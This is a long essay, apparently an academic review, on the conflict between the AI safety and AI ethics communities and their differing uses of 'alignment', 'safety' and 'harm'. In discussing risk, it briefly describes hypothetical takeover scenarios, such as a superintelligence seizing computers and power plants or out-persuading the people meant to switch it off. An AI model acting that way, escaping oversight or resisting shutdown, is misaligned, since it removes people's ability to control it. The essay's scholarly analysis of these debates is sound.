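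By the summer, people on each side were denying that the other deserved a hearing. Bender wrote that the worried elites were "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Bristow and colleagues found critics who called the safety community's concerns pseudo-religious, detached from reality or without value. They also found safety advocates who dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as an argument about status, and some who gloated over their own side's press coverage. Most of these remarks were attempts to expel the other side from serious research or polite company. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check who said "pet issues" or in what context.

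### The AI Fringe

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused mainly on the most capable systems. A separate programme of events, the AI Fringe, ran around it. In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, Gina Helfrich, who manages a programme on technology ethics at the University of Edinburgh, calls existential risk "largely a bugbear and a distraction" and writes that people who share her view organised the Fringe. She says they wanted to discuss the technology's actual effects and include civil society and communities that such discussions had tended to leave out.

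In this case the government had drawn the boundary through its agenda and guest list, and access to ministers was at stake. The people behind the Fringe thought their subject belonged at the summit and were trying to widen that boundary. Their challenge was very mild, because running a second programme accuses nobody of bad science or bad faith, so safety researchers had little to rebut. But with two programmes, a visitor could spend the week hearing mostly about one set of harms.

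### The TESCREAL argument

*The TESCREAL Bundle* is the most ambitious attack on the safety community's standing. Gebru and Torres published it in April 2024, in the same special issue of *First Monday* as the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes that humans will transcend their biology, build superhuman minds and settle space. Rationalism is the movement around Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning.

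1. Eugenicists in early twentieth-century Britain and America wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They ranked people by supposed intelligence, and their programme was racist and ableist.
2. A second wave of eugenics, later in the century, hoped to improve people through technology such as genetic engineering. Transhumanism belongs to it. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist.
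3. The other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or overlap with it in members, ideas and a high regard for measured intelligence.
4. People from these movements founded or funded the companies now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work. They expect it to bring either utopia or extinction, and both expectations give them a reason to build it before somebody less careful does.
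5. "As a result", eugenic attitudes remain common in the movement to build AGI. Its systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and its leaders use the language of safety "to evade accountability".
6. Researchers should instead build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can specify and test what safety means for those.

The first four steps are claims about intellectual descent, which historians can check. The case is good for transhumanism, given Huxley, but weaker for effective altruism, much of which began with giving to the world's poorest people. Step five is about present motives, so it needs evidence about people alive now. Some exists, such as the racist email that Bostrom sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996 and apologised for in January 2023. But one man's email cannot establish what other people in the field, such as a newly hired interpretability researcher,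 believe.

*Against TESCREALISM*, a reply on the newsletter platform Substack, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a view by its origin. It points out that by this reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist, and adds that two movements can share members without sharing faults. The charge is fair against step five if that step depends entirely on the phrase "as a result". Gebru and Torres also assert that the attitudes persist today, which is a factual claim and commits no fallacy. However, they could show this without any history if it is true, and the history does not make anyone guilty if it is false.

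Other replies concern who holds these views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the idea that safety practitioners are uniformly committed to strong longtermism as an oversimplification. Bristow and colleagues note that Gebru and Torres themselves are uncertain how far AI developers and researchers endorse the ideologies. A summary by Globaia makes a similar concession and says that Gebru and Torres's claim concerns the ideologies that drive the race to AGI. On that reading, a safety researcher who wants to stop the race is not their main target. Step six also holds even if every earlier step is wrong, because it is hard to write a safety test for a machine with no specified purpose, whatever ideas led people to build it.

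This is boundary-work by expulsion, and it closely resembles the anatomists' attack on Combe's motives. The classification fails in one respect, because Gebru and Torres target an entire industry and its investors as well as rival researchers. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces the people who want to speed AI up and the people who fear it to the same origins. That may be correct as history, but a label that covers both groups does little to explain why they disagree so fiercely.

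### Accelerationists, populists and the lines of 2025 and 2026

Accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, have drawn a boundary of their own. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that listed ideas he regarded as enemies of technology and of life, including both "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He also embraced the label "TESCREAList", which Gebru and Torres had meant as criticism. Accelerationists like Andreessen see the two communities as a single obstacle, and the dispute is over whether anyone may regulate or slow the industry. This is expulsion again, but here the two communities are excluded from the group of people who favour progress. Membership of science, which Gieryn's scientists were guarding, is hardly at issue.

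A third group in the dispute focused on national security. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from 2023, calls this group "warriors", who talk about competition with China, and distinguishes them from "doomsayers" and "reformers". The essay openly sides with the reformers.

By 2025, new people were making some of the old accusations. That October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" had used almost the same word against the pause letter, though they wanted more regulation of AI companies and Sacks wanted less. Anthropic's leaders denied the charge.

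Populist critics of AI fit neither community well. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that developers can build it safely. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) drew attention to the scientists and celebrities who signed. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent on the American populist right, also signed. Populists of the right and left tend to object to lost jobs and to the power of a few rich men in California, so their complaints are closer to AI ethics than their politics are. The institute's willingness to collect such signatures suggests that it now cares more about the size of its coalition than about who counts as an expert.

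From the ethics side, Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, recommends a book on the legacies of eugenics as an antidote to both AI hype and "doomerism". Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, goes further, applying the TESCREAL argument directly to AI safety and claiming that the field's neglect of racism is "not an accident". Silva quotes Hinton's comparison of the two threats but omits Hinton's remark that discrimination needs urgent attention.

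Silva also offers new evidence from a language model that sorted 69,290 conference papers by subject. Of the 2,182 papers it classed as safety, only 8 mentioned race. Silva had instructed the model to class research on discrimination as ethics and to give each paper a single label, so the result is partly due to these definitions. Silva would probably respond by criticizing the safety community for using the same definitions.

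Research papers contain very little of this hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate about 3,500 papers from both communities on how they treat the other side. The model classed only 32 as "radical confrontation", meaning direct efforts to discredit the opponent, and AI ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be classed this way. The quarrel took place mainly in open letters, interviews and social media posts, which reach far more people than conference papers do, including students who were deciding which community to join.

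## What the disagreement is about, and whether one concern displaces the other

The disagreement is poorly described as one between near-term and long-term risks, though people on both sides described it that way in the quarrels of 2023. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) had already argued that this description combines at least four separate questions. Carina Prunkl, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, then at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, presented the paper at AIES, one of the few venues where both communities might hear it.

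### Four questions inside one distinction

A researcher can study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones (*capabilities*). The effects of either may arrive immediately or decades later (*impacts*). Researchers may understand those effects well or speculate about them (*certainty*), and the effects may be small or enormous (*extremity*). All four are matters of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone add that only capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity are closer to people's reasons for picking a topic.

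Six research topics, placed roughly on these dimensions, do not form two clusters:

| Topic | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring software | Current | Now | High | Severe for those rejected |
| Inequality that automated decisions make permanent | Current | Over decades | Moderate | Large |
| Changing norms about privacy | Current | Over decades | Low | Possibly large |
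| Mass job losses | Somewhat more advanced | Within 5–10 years | Moderate | Large |
| AI help with making biological weapons | Current or slightly better | Within years | Low | Very large |
| Losing control of a superintelligence | Far more advanced | Unknown | Low | Extinction |

A specialist would probably contest some of these entries, but only the top and bottom rows fit the stereotype of near-term and long-term work. Prunkl and Whittlestone were most worried about topics like inequality and privacy, where today's systems may have lasting consequences. People who think in terms of two camps tend to overlook these topics because they involve neither advanced AI nor an immediate injury. Both researchers placed their own work in this area, so they had an interest in calling it neglected.

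The two labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on its arriving soon, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

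Bristow and colleagues call the opposition a "false binary". They object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while a system that escapes control could do serious damage within a decade. Describing one's own concerns as "long-term" is also self-flattering, and "near-term" can make everyone else sound short-sighted. They then list questions on which people's answers do not follow the camps, such as whether openly released models are dangerous and whether competition makes the technology's path inevitable.

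Their worry comes from political science. When people adopt opinions as a package, fewer of them hold the mixed views that help each group understand the other, and conflict gets worse. One of the five remedies they propose is the "surprising validator", a person who says in public that the other side is right about something. This is sensible but limited, because careers can be divided even where the division of opinion is false. A researcher with mixed views must still decide which conference to attend and which funder to ask.

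### Uncertain catastrophes and documented harms

Some of the disagreement remains once the labels are set aside, and most of that comes from different views of how likely AI is to escape human control. Bristow and colleagues consider this one of the root differences. Safety researchers generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers arguing that people who fear losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Critics have to make that argument again for each generation of systems, and it gets harder to make as the systems improve.

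People often compare an unlikely disaster with a familiar harm by multiplying the probability of each by its consequence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates this with a medical chatbot. If 1% of consultations produce bad advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The same calculation works for larger stakes. Suppose faulty AI in hospitals and cars is certain to kill 10,000 people over the next decade, and there is a one in a thousand chance that AI kills all 8 billion of us.

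Expected deaths from the catastrophe = 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

That is 800 times the documented toll. The catastrophe would be the larger expected harm unless its probability were below about one in 800,000. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial against "doomsday" talk, has a version of this principle in its title: the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

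One objection is that nobody knows the probability. The chatbot's 1% could come from counting mistakes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, but that figure only summarizes opinions. Critics object to such estimates, and Bristow and colleagues note that some safety researchers also want their colleagues to stop quoting them.

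The guesswork matters even more when someone has to choose what to work on, because the choice depends on how much difference the work would make. A safety project that removes a thousandth of the one-in-a-thousand risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation, while a project that halves the documented deaths saves 5,000. A modest change in either guess would reverse the ranking, and nobody can defend a figure like "a thousandth" to within a factor of ten.

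This objection does not justify ignoring the catastrophe, since anyone who declines to estimate its probability and then acts as if it were zero has still made an estimate. But it does mean the calculation can't settle the argument. If a longtermist counts trillions of future people, no documented harm ever takes priority, and many readers will take that as a reason to distrust the method.

Multiplication also does not account for who suffers. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, and the ethics agenda as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving extra weight to the worst off. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still choose different work. Prunkl and Whittlestone similarly argue that someone who believes in helping the worst off first would probably study AI's effects on social justice, whatever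 that person thought about speculative risks.

### Where harm comes from and who defines it

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* contrasts two diagnoses of failure. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers look at the people and institutions around the system and the inequalities already present in them. If hiring software rejects qualified women, a safety researcher might try to correct what the software optimises, while an ethics researcher might ask why the company automated the decision and whether rejected applicants can appeal. Both diagnoses can be right about the same software, in which case fixing only one problem leaves part of the harm in place.

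The institutional diagnosis can support a stronger conclusion, that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this reasoning as the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation, which we already have good reasons to reduce.

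Swoboda and colleagues reply that society can work on both. They also see a dilemma in the word "frailty". If it covers every decision that turns out badly, then all technological harm is due to frailty, and the argument gives no guidance. If it means something more specific, we may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter. Their reply seems right, but the frailty argument still has some force as a claim about proportion, because a regulator who can make companies test their products is useful whichever diagnosis is correct.

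A related argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and others add that a superintelligence would need humans to supply its chips and electricity. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have such chances before a superintelligence exists, and they read the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to use one. They doubt that people would still have them afterwards, because a superintelligence could by definition out-plan and out-persuade the people meant to switch it off.

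The disagreement is also about who decides what counts as harm. Ethics researchers complain that affluent, highly educated men in a few countries chose the safety community's priorities and then presented them as humanity's. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to both communities, so an ethics researcher in California who speaks for "affected communities" is open to it too. The paper argues that neither the talk of utopia and extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes the global South's prospects, and it points to Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models existed.

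### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two concerns by asking what an existential catastrophe would look like. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls *decisive*, a single abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. For example, a superintelligence with a harmful goal takes over computers, then factories and power plants. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing in the system slows the process. In the *accumulative* picture, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken institutions over years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change similarly builds up from emissions that each do little harm.

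To illustrate, Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040 and calls the scenario MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, fabricated video has made public argument nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Citizens no longer believe official information, governments are too occupied with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

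The two views of AI risk call for different kinds of governance. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. Dealing with accumulating damage requires many bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy recovered from Covid-19, so the example is evidence that damage spreads quickly, not that it would be permanent, which is what the objection disputes. Kasirzadeh also concedes that researchers cannot yet identify the thresholds at which accumulated damage becomes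 critical. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the scenario is conceivable, but describing it doesn't establish how likely it is.

Before Kasirzadeh, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that the harms of existing systems can magnify other existential risks. Both arguments give safety researchers a reason to care about surveillance or disinformation. They do less for ethics researchers, who already thought surveillance was wrong whether or not it threatened civilisation. They also leave out many present harms. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications, and it is hard to see how unfair loan refusals would help bring down a power grid. If funders ranked present harms by how much they contribute to collapse, some of the AI ethics community's central subjects would come last.

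### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

Kate Crawford called worry about superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and a committee of the British House of Lords later warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

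Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias and fraud. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they acknowledge some trade-offs.

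One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they have a stake in the question. Their examples also reflect policy at the time they wrote. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and President Trump revoked Biden's order. They also treat the argument as a claim about four effects, which makes it easier to refute than the simpler worry that time spent on extinction leaves less time for other problems.

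The best direct test concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

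The main effects of the existential-risk headlines were as follows, with the adjusted P value in brackets. The P value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, and it is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
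| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose or stayed about the same, which suggests that the headlines did not distract people from those harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the fall, but it included no Britons, so the result has not been retested in Britain. Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

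The paper's title is a little stronger than these results. In a University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones. Participants read five headlines once, after a year in which newspapers had been full of warnings about extinction, so even the group that read no headlines in the study had probably seen many of these warnings. The ratings are also a weak test of displacement, because a person can give every harm a nine out of ten, while a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Studies 1 and 2 also asked participants to rank the risks, which is closer to dividing a budget, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

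Most critics were worried about distracting donors, ministers and talented students, not the public. *Mind the Gap!* names talent, funding and attention as the resources at stake. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

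Evidence about institutions is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving money. This rules out a collapse, but ethics funding might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. Whether research on extinction took money from ethics also depends on who funded it. A donor who cares only about existential risk would not have paid for research on hiring software instead, whereas a government research council with one budget for "AI risk" might have. Displacement is most plausible where a fixed total has to be divided, as with the agenda of a two-day summit or a parliamentary committee's calendar, but no one seems to have measured it there.

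Warning about extinction may not even be an effective way to win public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to press for AI governance, and they argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not led to lasting public action. If they are right, campaigners worried about catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

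### The complaint about tractability

Safety researchers and engineers have their own complaint, which *Mind the Gap!* calls the scoping argument. Ethics researchers recommend "justice" or "inclusivity", but an engineer who agrees may still not know what to change in the training data or the code. A team told to reduce how often a model gives dangerous instructions at least has something to measure.

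This is a fair description of some papers, but ethics research has also produced much that engineers can use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to methods for detecting bias, auditing procedures, datasheets, and model cards. Datasheets record where a dataset came from and how its makers collected it, while model cards report what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. Two of the industry's best-known critics led the work on these documents, Timnit Gebru on datasheets and Margaret Mitchell on model cards.

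Ethics researchers can also reject the standard that engineers must be able to use their recommendations. Some recommendations are for legislators or for the managers who decide whether to deploy a system, and a decision not to deploy requires no change to the code. An engineer who finds such advice unusable may not be its intended reader.

Sceptics once made the same complaint about safety research. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there, so he did not see how anyone could work on the problem productively. The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in effect answered him by turning a vague fear into experiments that people could run. Datasheets and model cards did something similar for transparency. Justice is harder to make concrete, because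 people who agree that a system should be just may disagree about what that requires, and an engineer can't settle the question by choosing a metric.

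## Which words the two communities share and what each means by them

Safety researchers and ethics researchers use many of the same words, such as "harm" and "robust". A shared word helps them work together only if it is tied to something both can check. At the Berkeley museum, a trapper didn't need to know why Grinnell wanted a skull, because both men could see whether it was broken. A word passes a similar test if people from both communities can use it to set a joint task and would agree on whether someone had misapplied it.

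Confusion over words also occurs outside these two communities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks agreeing on a standard taxonomy ninth in cost-effectiveness among its proposals. One of its examples is "AI security", which can mean protecting a model from hackers or protecting a country from what advanced AI makes possible.

### Alignment

A common definition of alignment is making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intended. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives this definition but adds that scientists know little about what goals or values, if any, today's models have. Much safety research therefore deals only with behaviour, and an aligned system is one that behaves as intended. Somebody specifies what the system should do, and researchers check whether it does that, including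 in situations its designers did not foresee.

Suppose landlords order a program that rejects every applicant who has ever complained about repairs, and it does so without error. The program is aligned on the fidelity definition because it does what its operators intended. An ethics researcher would object to that intention and ask why the tenants' values did not count. Victor Zhenyi Wang, writing for Tech Policy Press, asks whether the discrimination that automated systems already cause shows that AI is misaligned. On the fidelity definition, it does only if the operators wanted something else.

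In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how the alignment literature treats values. They started from four much-cited papers, most of them on training language models with human feedback, collected 576 papers that cite them, and closely read the 94 that treated value alignment as a central subject. Most of the 94 did not define values and relied instead on people's preferences, such as which of two answers a rater liked better. The reliance on preferences is partly due to the method, since a sample built from papers on human feedback was likely to favor them. The lack of definitions is more significant because value alignment was a central subject of these papers.

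The vagueness also matters outside research. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company described them as value-aligned, though nobody had independently evaluated that description. Evaluating it would probably have required first deciding whose values to use.

Safety researchers themselves disagree about the word "alignment". *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions both Stuart Russell's "value alignment" and Paul Christiano's "intent alignment". An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator wants something good.

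The ambiguity mostly disappears when a researcher names the people or the document that a model should match. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), compared a language model's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in different countries. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. A safety researcher could repeat this measurement without sharing Johnson's philosophy, and both would notice if someone had used the wrong country's data. But neither community would be satisfied with "close to the Dutch answers", which is a much narrower claim than "aligned".

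### Safety

Wang's article for Tech Policy Press argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object, something different groups can share while understanding it differently. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treats a system as safe if independent audits and other checks keep its ordinary risks, including discrimination, acceptably low. SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed, aimed to prevent mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. President Biden's executive order on AI used "safety" for concerns ranging from civil rights to biological weapons, so people with different fears could support it. At the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris used this looseness to challenge the agenda. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes,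 and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

Wang is right that the phrase "AI safety" brings people together, but the museum also depended on exact rules for handling specimens. "AI safety" has no such rules, so two officials can both support it and have no way to settle whether a particular model is safe. People can also redefine such a loose phrase to suit their own aims. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes Elon Musk's effort to make it mean removing the guardrails that stop a model from producing offensive text.

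In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much wider definition of AI safety that would include any research project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. Many safety researchers would agree if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the field often works with narrower definitions in practice. The "Catastrophic Conception" restricts AI safety mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the "Engineering Conception" restricts it to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

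They judge these definitions by two purposes. The first is to explain why the field's central projects belong together. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because of the text it was trained on, and a definition that covers only the instructions hides this common cause. The engineering definition would exclude work like Bostrom's on superintelligence, which is central to the field but isn't engineering.

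The second purpose is to reduce harm. Under the catastrophic definition, if two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that connected its results to future systems would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, because the people who make that connection mostly already accept the catastrophic view. They want funders and governments to judge each project by the harm it would prevent. They also recommend that both kinds of research appear at the same venues and that AI companies combine their ethics and safety teams. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a related case in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), warning that tying safety to extinction may put off researchers with other motives and may turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

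Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophic risk would still come first if it prevented the most harm, although they suspect that other work prevents more. This is the weaker half of their argument. They compare a community that always backs the most useful research with communities that ignore part of the problem, and the first does better almost by definition. A real funder can only guess roughly which research is most useful, and specialists who never attempt the comparison might prevent more harm than generalists who get it wrong.

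*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) collects other objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that people worried about deepfakes should just say "deepfakes". Albergotti points out that the US workplace safety regulator does not also retrain workers who lose their jobs. His point counts against merging the teams more than against the broader definition, since one field can contain separate specialties, as medicine includes both surgery and psychiatry.

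AI ethics researchers also have a reason to hesitate to join "AI safety" if the term means reducing harm, because they would have to leave out part of their subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people whom a system has already harmed.

Some of the argument about the definition of "AI safety" is boundary-work, in which each side accuses the other of moving the boundary. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he suspected researchers on bias of widening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House Blueprint, said that the field had always had a broad definition and that the British government was trying to narrow it. Yudkowsky has the better case on the history of the phrase, because Axios traces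 it to people worried about catastrophe, as do Harding and Kirk-Giannini. But it soon spread beyond that group, and by 2016 Amodei and colleagues were already using it for accidents with cleaning robots.

Both communities use the word "safety" in ways that are new to a safety engineer. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineers' usual definition, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that the term has since spread to new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder ones, such as a chatbot's effect on its users' mood. Extinction would already count as a harm to health, but they treat existential risk as new partly because it also covers the loss of human control over the future. They take no position on whether the change is good overall. The broader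 meaning may lead developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, but if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone choose between issues.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. A medical pump that delivers exactly the dose its programmers intended meets its requirements but is still unsafe if that dose is lethal.

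Some people have replaced the word "safety" with "security". *Alignment and Safety, part one*, a post on LessWrong, says that opponents of regulation use the association between "AI safety" and "wokeness" to dismiss fears about unemployment and extinction, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security". Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. The new name may not help much, because people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025).

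### Harm

Safety papers usually use the word "harm" for what a model produces, while ethics papers use it for what people suffer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, describes users tricking models into producing "harmful text or instructions". Silva found this difference across thousands of conference abstracts. Safety researchers wrote about attacks, outputs and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), while ethics researchers wrote about bias, fairness and groups. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Silva did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, which makes the gap look larger.

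The two meanings of "harm" can lead to different conclusions about whether a developer has made a model less harmful. Silva lists papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter cuts a chatbot's abusive replies from 50 in every thousand to 10, but also wrongly blocks 8% of inoffensive messages in African American English, compared with 2% of those in standard English. A team that counts outputs would correctly report that harm had fallen by 80%. A team that studies users would also be correct in reporting that the filter was four times as likely to block an inoffensive message if it was in African American English.

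Describing harm by counting outputs leaves out harm that happens before a model produces anything, such as the energy used to train it or the treatment of the workers who process its data. Smart and colleagues cite the further criticism that developers who train a model to be "harmless" settle for the least harmful answer available and ignore the causes of harm. Describing harm by its victims works poorly for instructions for a chemical weapon, which are dangerous before anyone uses them and could hurt almost anybody.

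The two communities could still test the filter together. They would need to agree on a set of messages in both dialects, then report how many replies were abusive and how many messages were wrongly blocked. Either side could then point out errors in the other's counts, even if they never agreed on which count matters more.

### Shared lists of risks

Several organisations have tried to give everyone a common vocabulary. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

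- accuracy and consistency in its intended use
- safety
- resistance to attacks and the ability to recover from them
- openness about how it was built and used, with someone answerable for it
- explanations of how it works and what its outputs mean
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST uses "safe" in the engineers' sense, so it puts discrimination under fairness. It also divides bias into three kinds: systemic bias in institutions and society, computational and statistical bias (often from unrepresentative samples), and bias in human thinking. These distinctions help clarify terms such as "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* highlights. A researcher who studies hiring software could easily mistake automation bias for a kind of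 discrimination.

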